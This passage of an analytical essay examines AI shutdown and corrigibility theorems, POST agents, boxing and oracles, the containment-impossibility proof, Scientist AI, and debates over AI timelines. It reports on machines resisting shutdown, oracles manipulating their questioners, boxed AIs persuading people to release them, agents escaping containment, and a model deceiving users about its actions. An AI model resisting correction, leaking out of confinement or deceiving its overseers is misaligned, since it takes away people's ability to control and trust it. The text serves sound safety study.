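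Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain machine lets people correct it because it expects to learn something from the correction. Once it expects to learn nothing more from them, it will act on its best estimate of the right values, and the off switch becomes an obstacle. This is harmless if the estimate is right, but the machine can learn only what its design allows, so the estimate may still be wrong.

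*Corrigibility* gives an example in which a machine's uncertainty about its goal does not make it accept correction. Programmers build the machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them, expecting that they can just tell it if they are unhappy. The machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists when people try to stop it from drugging them. It learns from evidence, but it does not consider the possibility that drugging everyone is wrong.

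*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's action would be the best one under either of two goals, even a well-designed machine cannot become certain which goal she has by watching that action, however competent she is. If everything she does suits both goals equally well, the machine cannot learn anything about which one she has by watching her. This doubt still gives the machine reason to defer to her about the switch, as long as it expects her decision to depend on her goal.

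Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. A robot with another way to find out might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide.

These conditions are easy to leave out of a summary. Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, and Peter Norvig wrote in the 2020 edition of their AI textbook that a machine has a positive incentive to allow its own shutdown "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". Some readers objected that this could not be true of machines in general. The claim does hold in the textbook's example, where a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman or ask her first. Asking is better by exactly the harm she would prevent, which is zero only if the robot is sure she would like the room.

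Outside such examples the claim is false, because uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient to give a machine an incentive to allow itself to be switched off. A machine that earns 150 points for stopping has that incentive without being uncertain about anything. A robot that is 95% sure, working for a person who errs 10% of the time, is still uncertain but does better by ignoring her. The error is in the summary, not the theorem, which states its assumption about the person explicitly. Anyone who learned the result from that sentence would think it much more general than it is.

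### When the machine has seen something the person hasn't

The original game also assumes that the person has all the relevant information the robot has, which is an odd assumption to make about a machine cleverer than she is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops that assumption. In this version, the machine has exactly the same goals as the person, and she is perfectly rational, but each has observed something the other hasn't.

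In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained code for the job that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Her operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
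|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks before running the code, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the code would do harm on average, and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The machine does better by running old-version code without asking and asking only about new-version code. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. This is the best average the two of them can achieve, and it requires the machine to bypass her half the time.

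Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer to a person without loss if she has seen everything the machine has seen, and that it never needs to defer if it has seen everything she has seen. A superintelligence might come close to the second case, although it would still lack whatever she knows about her own wishes.

Giving the person more information can make the machine ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Letting the machine send slightly more informative messages can also make it ask less often, and in one construction a single extra possible message takes it from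 always asking to hardly ever asking. If it can tell her everything it has seen, always asking is again as good as any other policy.

In all these examples the person ends up better off, so the machine is hardly misbehaving. But an outside observer who sees a system bypass its switch has to decide whether it did so for her benefit, and only the system has seen the evidence that would settle the question. The model also assumes that there is a single decision and that asking the person takes no time or effort. Garber and colleagues note that earlier work found the original game's main results to depend on the second assumption.

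### An agent with no opinion about when it stops

The off-switch game assumes a machine that is trying to serve the person. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has looked for a design that would be safe even if training gave the machine some other objective. Thornley's version of the problem is to build an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and is otherwise competent.

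In 2024, Thornley published theorems on why it is difficult to build an agent that accepts being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists six conditions behind the main theorem. Most are ordinary requirements of consistency, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed is that the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Under these conditions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that expects a better outcome if it stops will reliably try to get it pressed. Thornley also proved that patience makes the problem worse, since an agent that cares more about the distant future will sacrifice more to control the button.

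Thorstad objects that these are the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting he has found on the pavement, but prefer to drop it once his owner tells him to. A request to shut down is likewise evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares what people want will treat it that way. Thornley showed that it would be hard to make an agent that always does what people want, but an agent that sometimes disobeys, as Thorstad's own dog does, need not be one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

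This fairly limits what the theorem proves about real systems. It is a weaker reason for confidence, because it repeats the argument of the off-switch game. That argument works if the agent cares about people's wishes and treats a request as good evidence of them, and Carey's faulty machine does not meet that condition.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way around these theorems by dropping an assumption they share, that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two outcomes or values them exactly equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. Somebody who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music will usually still be unable to choose if the law firm adds a pound to the salary, so they don't value the two exactly equally. Thornley would train agents to lack preferences in this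 way between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. The agent would prefer a good short trajectory to a bad short one, and a good long trajectory to a bad long one, but have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

Suppose blocking the switch costs such an agent one coin. Whether its run turns out short or long, it ends up a coin worse off than it could have been in a run of that length. An ordinary agent would accept the loss for a better chance of a long run with more coins. The POST agent does not weigh short runs against long ones, so it leaves the switch alone. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, it will never accept a loss to shift the odds between earlier and later shutdown. The main attraction of the idea is that this holds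 even if the agent's preferences among runs of the same length are badly misaligned.

Thorstad thinks POST makes an agent give up too much. He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer for it whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST agent similarly ignores how its actions affect how long it runs. If pressing a button would give it time to collect far more coins, it still presses only half the time, and there is no upper limit on how many coins it can lose this way. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but nobody has yet tested this properly. The loss should be small for jobs of a fixed length and large for jobs that require the agent to keep itself running.

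POST by itself also doesn't prevent an agent from building other agents. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, the reply is that the easiest new agent to make is an exact copy, which would have the same lack of preference, and that a POST agent would not give up anything to keep its copying secret. This makes the problem easier to notice but doesn't remove it.

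Other recent work also avoids putting everything into one score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button across a class of problems in which the agent can shut down but can also tamper with its own reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the game in which a machine assists a person. "Non-Archimedean" means that some things outrank others by more than any finite amount. If obeying a shutdown command outranks the task in this way, the 90% threshold disappears, because no benefit from the task is large enough to justify disobedience. The car would then also have to stop when the toddler told it to, which may be an acceptable drawback in a machine that could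 do great damage.

### From equations to language models

These theorems concern agents whose preferences a mathematician can write down. A language model learns to predict text, then to produce answers that earn high ratings. Its developers don't give it an explicit list of things the user might want, with a probability for each, and have it compute whether to wait. It may behave as if they did, but the off-switch theorem doesn't guarantee that. Garber and colleagues cite an argument for building systems differently, with assistance games instead of human ratings as the basis for training, because a system would then learn what people want and act on it in a single process, and could ask questions along the way.

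The pessimistic theorems don't transfer easily to real models either. One, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), concerns an agent in a situation it never met in training. For every reward function that fits the training and favours shutdown in the new situation, they construct another that fits equally well and favours carrying on. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them, it will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that training still constrains what a model does in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He is right that real models don't satisfy the assumption of equal likelihood. Whether they generalise as well about shutdown has to be settled by experiments, such as the shutdown tests on real models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn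 any trajectory into a test of shutdown behaviour.

Few of the proposed designs have been tested in experiments. One exception came in 2016, when Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods can reach the same best behaviour whether or not people interrupt them during training. This helps with the risk of accidentally teaching a system to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't stop a capable planner from working out for itself that shutdown would keep it from achieving its goals.

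Thornley's proposal is another exception. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* tested it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to larger learning agents and to language models. In training, the agent faces the same situation many times and receives less reward each time it repeats a run of the same length. It therefore learns to vary the length at random while still doing well whichever length it chooses. On new grids, the trained agents collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, depending on the learning algorithm. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the randomness prevents overfitting. The result does not answer Thorstad, because the measure leaves out the coins that an agent misses by choosing a short run.

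*Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice* has the fullest results for language models. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them on 2,048 written problems, each with a good and a bad short option and a good and a bad long option. The test used 500 problems of a different kind, in which a model could give something up to make an early shutdown less likely. Training lowered the average probability of that choice from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Llama also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to influence shutdown even where, according to the theory, it should.

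This is evidence that the idea can carry over, at least a little, from equations to a language model. But the models were choosing among labelled options, and the researchers measured the probability of each choice without having the models carry any of them out. An agent with an email account and a week-long task has no such list to choose from. The theorem also concerns an agent that never gives anything up to influence its shutdown, and 30% is far from never. The results look better if a model always takes its most likely option. Giving something up to influence shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of the problems before training and on about 1% afterwards. Which figure matters in practice depends on whether the people running the model let it pick its answers partly at random.

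## "We can keep it in a box", from early thought experiments to internet-connected assistants

Somebody who doubts that people would use an off switch in time might prefer never to give the machine the means to do harm. Boxing is sealing a system off so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as a screen that one person reads. It is attractive because nobody has to get the machine's objective right. If the box holds, a machine with a terrible objective can't do much to pursue it.

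*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions the extreme case of a machine inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A completely isolated machine would be useless, so most proposals leave one channel open. One such proposal is an oracle, a boxed system that only answers questions. It can't send email, spend money or run code outside its box, and a person decides what to do with each answer. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested a stricter version that answers only yes or no, which gives it less opportunity to persuade people.

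### A useful box has a hole in it

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a more elaborate box, a simulated world whose laws let nothing out. AI systems would develop inside it while people watched from outside to see whether the systems were safe. Chalmers concluded that a perfectly sealed world is either impossible or pointless. A system is useless if nobody learns anything from it, but anyone who does learn something may act differently, so the system has already affected the outside world.

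In a 2014 piece on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked how a virtual intelligence could "leak" into our world, and whether it would be like a Star Trek hologram gone nuts. He thought it would be easiest to unplug the machines. But information leaks out whenever somebody reads the screen, and unplugging the machines works only if the people who have read it still want to unplug them.

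Chalmers worried as much about information getting into the box as about information getting out. A system that understands human psychology can work out how to persuade people to release it, perhaps by saying it could cure diseases or end poverty. To prevent this, its makers would have to keep it from seeing human writing, or even hints that somebody had designed its world. Developers of language models instead train them on enormous amounts of human writing from the start.

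He thought that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because people could study those systems there before giving them any control over the real world. This is a good defence of boxing as a temporary precaution, as long as people use the time to find out whether the system is safe.

### What forty answers can do

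Even an oracle that answers only yes or no can convey a lot, because each answer doubles the number of possibilities it can distinguish. Twenty answers are enough for just over a million possibilities, which is why the game of Twenty Questions is playable. An oracle that could choose its answers freely could use forty of them to pick out any one of about a trillion (2⁴⁰) messages.

If the worry is a secret message, forty yes-or-no answers are less alarming than they sound. It takes almost five answers to specify one letter, so forty spell out only eight letters, or four words if they are chosen from an agreed list of 1,024. Four words in a code that nobody knows about won't persuade anyone to open a box.

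The oracle doesn't need a code, though. Suppose some chemists are designing a drug and ask it forty yes-or-no questions about what to put in. The oracle's answers determine which of about a trillion possible drugs they make. The chemists know exactly what they have made, but they may not know what it will do to people, which is also why they needed an oracle to help them choose.

Checking the answers limits how much an oracle can influence which drug is made. If the chemists can verify thirty of the forty answers, an oracle that has to avoid detection can choose only the other ten, which lets it pick from 1,024 drugs instead of a trillion. An oracle is therefore much safer for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. It is easy to check that two numbers multiply to give a third, for example, but there is no quick way to check that a drug will cause no harm over thirty years.

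Written answers can convey much more information than yes-or-no answers. If each word carries as much as ten yes-or-no answers, a 300-word page can carry as much as 3,000, which is plenty for an argument. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in typed conversations and persuaded some of the volunteers to let him out. These games are weak evidence about real systems because there were only a few, he kept the conversations secret, and little was at stake.

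### Why an oracle might not stay in its box

Slate Star Codex summarizes Russell's reply to boxing as the claim that a smart enough system could probably find ways to affect the world anyway. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues more specifically that an oracle has to know about the world to answer questions about it, and that its own surroundings are part of that world. A system trying to give the best possible answers therefore has a reason to study the computer it runs on and the people who ask the questions, even if nobody designed it to be curious about them.

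An oracle would also benefit from changing its situation, because more computing power or easier questions would help it answer more accurately. Suppose it gets 60% of hard questions right and 99% of easy ones. It could raise its score by thinking harder, or by steering people towards easy questions, such as what seven times eight is. As with the coffee robot, it could have these incentives without a built-in wish to escape.

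Like Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, Russell's applies only to a system that plans. An oracle that chooses its answers for their effects has a reason to influence the people who ask. A weather model is also an oracle of a sort, and a faster computer would improve its forecasts too, but it doesn't choose forecasts in order to get one. Russell's argument is therefore a strong objection to boxing a planner, but it leaves open whether people could build a very capable oracle that doesn't plan.

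Russell's remaining objection is that no firewall yet keeps out even human hackers, who regularly get through the defences of companies and governments. It would be odd to rely on the same defences against something cleverer. The comparison slightly understates the case for boxing, because a company has to stay connected to its customers, whereas an oracle could run on a computer with no network connection. But somebody would still have to carry the questions in and the answers out, and that person may be easier to get past than the firewall.

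Firewalls and similar barriers have recently failed to contain some AI agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio counts the July attack on Hugging Face among the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped containment. These agents had many more ways to act than an oracle that can only answer questions, but they were also far less capable than the superintelligence that a box is supposed to hold.

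Russell nevertheless concedes that if superintelligence were only a decade away, he would want people to build an oracle rather than an agent. This is sensible even if all his objections to boxing are right, because an oracle's answer has to go through a person, who can ask for a second opinion, wait a month or ignore it, whereas an agent's action may take effect before anybody looks at it. Boxing would then be an emergency plan that reduces the risk, which is much less than the reply promises.

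### The proof that containment is impossible

In January 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues published a mathematical proof that seemed to rule out boxing. The Max Planck Society, one co-author's institution, announced it under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is correct, but it establishes much less than that.

It starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually finish and others run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can take any program, with any input, and always determine correctly which of the two will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether a procedure could determine if a program will harm people. Suppose somebody had such a harm checker. They could then do the following:

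1. Take any program T, together with its input.
2. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Give the new program to the harm checker.

The new program is harmful if T finishes and harmless if T runs forever. Correctly checking it for harm would therefore reveal whether T finishes, and this would work for every T. Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether every program finishes, so the harm checker can't exist.

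To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues further assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, so predicting the machine would mean predicting all programs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a reply the next month. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument back to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that it also works for other properties of programs, such as whether a program tests for prime numbers. Rice ruled out a procedure that works for *every* program, but an individual program can still be perfectly predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

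The two sides also disagree about whether designers could avoid the problem by restricting what the machine runs. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that they could not, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs a fully general programming language and takes the state of the whole world as input. CSER replies that a machine able to run any program need not run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and engineers could design a machine whose choices are easier to follow than a person's. CSER's argument is logically stronger, but it grants that in practice complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees.

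The theorem also sets a standard that a box doesn't have to meet. Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a machine as stopping it when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, so the checker must make no mistakes in either direction. A box also stops harmless actions. Somebody could build a checker that passes a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. If it worked from a correct definition of harm, it would never pass a harmful program, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But it would also block many harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones. Chalmers found much the same trade-off without mathematics.

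The proof also works only if T can run forever. If operators stop every program after an hour, the proof no longer applies, although predicting what a program will do within that hour may still be too hard in practice.

One of the paper's examples now counts partly against its argument. A busy beaver is the program that does the most before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general procedure can find the busy beaver for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues used this to show how hard containment must be, and pointed out that the busy beaver was still unknown even for programs with five internal states, because there were about 40 that nobody had proved would run forever.

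Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled them in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They examined 181,385,789 programs and proved whether each one stops. The longest-running program that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Because no single method can decide whether every program stops, they combined many partial methods and wrote individual proofs for the last 13 programs. One of those behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. In 1990, a leading researcher on the problem had predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer.

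So a problem can be undecidable in general while people solve every case they need. But solving the five-state case took decades, and some programs with six states look as hard as famous open problems in mathematics. With 748 states, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to find the answer. An AI system is far larger than any of these programs, but its designers, unlike the busy beaver researchers, need to understand only the program they decide to build, and they can try to write it so that it is easy to check.

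Alfonseca and colleagues themselves remark that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. This is a fair point, but it also shows that the theorem has little to do with superintelligence. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program. People worry about a superintelligence because of what it could do and what its objective might be, and the proof doesn't depend on either.

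Alfonseca has a better argument that needs no theorem. Yuan (2021) reported for the news site Synced that he believes people could not fully control even an AI as intelligent as a person, and that he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. No one can, although prisons hold most of their inmates most of the time. That record is tolerable for prisons, but it might not be for a system that could cause a global catastrophe with a single escape. He also said that if AI of that kind never arrives, the proof will be "just a theoretical exercise".

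### Is anyone building the box?

The most serious attempt to build something like an oracle comes from Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They wanted it to help human scientists, check AI agents' actions, and help researchers build even more capable systems safely. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with $40 million from philanthropists, to build it.

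According to LawZero, an agent needs, among other things, the means to act and goals to act on. A traditional box takes away the means, and Scientist AI is supposed to lack the goals as well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with earlier research on oracles, which tried to contain an existing superintelligence. The paper proposes training the system "within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

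Unlike a system given ordinary training, Scientist AI would learn from text by treating "somebody claimed X" as a different kind of statement from "X is true". If a character in a novel begs not to die, a language model may learn to imitate the plea, while Scientist AI would treat it as a fact about what somebody wrote, to be explained.

Scientist AI's training would also never reward an answer for what happens after people read it. It would reward only explaining a fixed set of data, whereas training on human ratings can teach a system to say whatever pleases people. This would remove the incentive that worried Russell, because a system that isn't rewarded for answering people's later questions has no reason to make those questions easier.

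Even an honest prediction can influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may affect how people vote, and a forecaster might learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. The 2025 proposal is to ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. A second copy of the system could also judge whether releasing a prediction would do harm, and hold it back if so.

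The 2026 paper argues that such training would very rarely produce a dangerous system by accident. As a rough illustration, suppose a system could cause a catastrophe only by giving one exact pattern of forty yes-or-no answers. Answering at random, it would produce that pattern about once in a trillion attempts. Serious deception takes many false answers that fit together, and there is no particular reason for training that never rewards the results of deception to favour the combinations that work. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of getting a dangerous system, given assumptions about the training and about how rare dangerous systems are.

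The argument depends on those assumptions. It measures safety against the best conclusion one could draw from the data, and that conclusion may be wrong. If the data misled the system about some poison, for example, many of its answers could be wrong in the same direction even if it had no hidden goal. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse the system, or larger systems that use it as a component.

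The design is still incomplete. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case resting on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

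It may not remain an oracle either. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than people had realised, and said they had missed this partly because of how he had presented it. LawZero says it is now researching versions that can act. Chalmers had expected something like this in 2010. He thought AI without goals of its own might be a useful first step, but was unlikely to last because somebody would eventually build AI with goals.

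Large companies already sell AI assistants that connect to the internet. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026, and on 2 December it opened them to customers who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request, depending on which accounts the user connects. Their main rival is Meta's assistant, Muse. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both can get access to a user's emails, logins and calendar.

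This is close to the reverse of an oracle. A 100-word email can carry as much information as 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and a purchase changes the world directly. The agent also learns a great deal about its user from the inbox, which is the kind of information Chalmers wanted to keep out of the box. There is still a box of sorts, since each Dot gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). But that computer is connected to the user's email and to the shops.

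None of this means that Dots or Muse are an existential risk. They are not superintelligent, and users choose which accounts to connect. But they show how companies behave when they have reason for caution. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is much better aligned. OpenAI deserves credit for holding back the worse model, but it still released the agents and gave the older model access to people's email.

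The reasons are mostly commercial. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who tested a Dot, needed to fill in a document for an insurance broker. The Dot helped by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. An oracle could have explained the questions, but Newton would have had to find the lease himself. Meta's incentive is even clearer. It offers Muse free and plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, so a version that could only answer questions would earn nothing.

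Slate Star Codex suggested in 2020 that Russell missed his best answer to the boxing reply. Russell expects nearly everybody to use AI for nearly everything, and keeping all those systems in boxes is no more plausible than "keeping transportation or electricity in a box". This objection doesn't depend on a machine being clever enough to escape, and it has held up better than the 2021 proof because people are now connecting AI agents to their own accounts.

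Bengio proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for an agent that works outside the box. A predictor with no goals would estimate how likely each of the agent's proposed actions was to cause harm, and block any that was too risky. How well this works depends on how cautious the guardrail is. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, its user faces two needless interruptions a day. The company selling the agent could prevent most of these by tolerating more risk, and its customers would probably prefer that.

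## "It is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", from 2015 to now

People who expect dangerous AI to be centuries away can leave later generations to work out how to switch it off or confine it. Andrew Ng gave this view its best-known form in 2015, when a journalist asked him about the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ng was then chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and had taught AI at Stanford and helped start Google Brain, Google's AI research group. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he replied that he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years, once people had settled Mars, overcrowding and pollution might be killing them there, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

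Ng thought evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but he had no idea how to do anything useful about it so far in advance. He could be wrong about the date and still be right that early work is mostly wasted.

Ng expected a long wait because translation programs still translated worse than people, even though the programs had by then been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. When the journalist asked whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years, he talked about algorithms and did not give a date.

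He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, the day after one of AlphaGo's victories. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he did not object to committees studying killer robots but said, "I don't want to be on it". That is a reasonable position for a busy engineer, but it hardly justifies everyone else dropping the subject.

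Ng was less relaxed in a Quora answer, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, where he wrote, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He added that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses. He said that nearly all the economic value of modern AI came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and that such examples are scarce. He wrote that everyone in his group hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but nobody could predict when it would come.

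That admission is hard to reconcile with "hundreds of years", because if the breakthrough is unpredictable, nobody can be confident that it is centuries away. Language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text, so at least one of the obstacles Ng named in 2016 lasted only a few years.

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Ng, who respected many of them, wrote that he did not see how this could happen and asked who could explain it to him. The conversations did not change his mind, and that December he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. He also accused large companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would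 "pull up the ladder" behind them.

Putting the risk of extinction at one in 10 million is a much bolder claim than the remark about Mars. If Ng gave human-level AI even a 1% chance of arriving within the century, he would have to believe it would then cause extinction only one time in 100,000. Someone who thinks nobody can predict the next breakthrough has no good basis for a number that small.

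In September 2026 Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. In his letter in *Halloween 2026* (2026), from his company's newsletter The Batch, he grants that AI's power leaves the field with "real problems to solve", then repeats the accusation. His conclusion has barely changed since 2015, but his argument has shifted from when dangerous AI will arrive to other people's motives, which have no bearing on the timing.

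Attention to extinction need not take attention away from nearer problems, though he assumes it does when he complains about misallocated resources. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control over AI in the same paragraph as cyberattacks and accidents in critical infrastructure.

### The asteroid, the settlers and Rutherford

In 2019, Russell answered the Mars remark with an analogy to an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one on course to hit the earth in 2069, Russell wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. There would be a worldwide emergency project at once, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. The analogy shows that a problem can be worth working on now even if it is fifty years away. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and everybody agrees on what happens when it lands, whereas Ng doubts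 that AI is on course to cause a disaster at all.

Russell also objected to the choice of Mars. The remark sounds sensible partly because nobody is seriously trying to move billions of people there. Companies and governments, however, are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

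Ng's and Russell's Mars analogies differ in how quickly things go wrong. In Ng's, the colony fills up over generations, and the settlers can deal with overcrowding when they see it coming. In Russell's, the settlers forgot to bring air and have only minutes to respond. Russell's is the better comparison if the first superintelligent system could already be beyond correction, and Ng's is better if people will have time to live with such systems and fix problems as they appear. The analogies are not evidence for either possibility.

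*Human Compatible* also gives an example of an expert badly misjudging how soon a breakthrough would come. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in London and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

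The story is a good reason not to plan around one eminent person's "never" or "not for centuries", but it doesn't show how often such people are wrong, because nobody retells the cases in which an expert dismissed an idea and nothing came of it. Szilard's idea also took twelve years to become a weapon. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium only in December 1938. The first reactor ran in 1942 and the first bombs fell in 1945, less than seven years after the discovery that made the idea practical. Physicists therefore had some warning, but not enough for a job that took twenty years.

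### Arrival time against preparation time

Russell's general point is that the right time to start preparing for a problem depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. A distant arrival date alone therefore doesn't show that it is too early to start.

Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes 20 years of work, and that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50. If people start now, there is a 40% chance that it arrives before they finish. If they start in ten years, they won't finish until year 30, and the chance rises to 60%. Each year of delay adds two percentage points. A catastrophe wouldn't necessarily follow if superintelligence arrived before the work was finished, and half-finished work may be a good deal better than none.

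Someone who mostly agrees with Ng should still care about this. Suppose she is 90% sure that superintelligence is centuries away, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the next 50 years. Starting now then has a 4% chance of being too late, and starting in ten years has a 6% chance. Avoiding the extra two percentage points would take ten years of some researchers' salaries. That might not be worthwhile for most problems, but it is a small price when being late could mean extinction. She could wait without adding to the risk only if she were practically certain that superintelligence is centuries away.

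The 20 years in this example is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real number. The calculation also assumes that a year of work now is worth the same as a year of work later, and people who make the best arguments for waiting reject that assumption.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson made one of these arguments in his 2020 piece *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell presents himself as asking only that some people look into the problem, but Hanson thought he was really making an enormous request, that AI and its neighbouring disciplines replace the standard model with machines that work out what everybody wants. Russell wanted them to start even though he guessed that superintelligence was about eighty years away and still needed several major breakthroughs.

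Hanson objected that people know far too little about such distant systems to redesign them now. Future AI might, for example, consist of many narrow services, none of which acts on the whole world. Engineers have nearly always waited until they had a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it from failing. In his version of the asteroid analogy, we have heard that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us in some way at some time, and that we will know a lot more about it a decade beforehand. He compared this to hearing in 1500 that nuclear weapons might be possible, when the sensible response would have been to collect general resources and wait.

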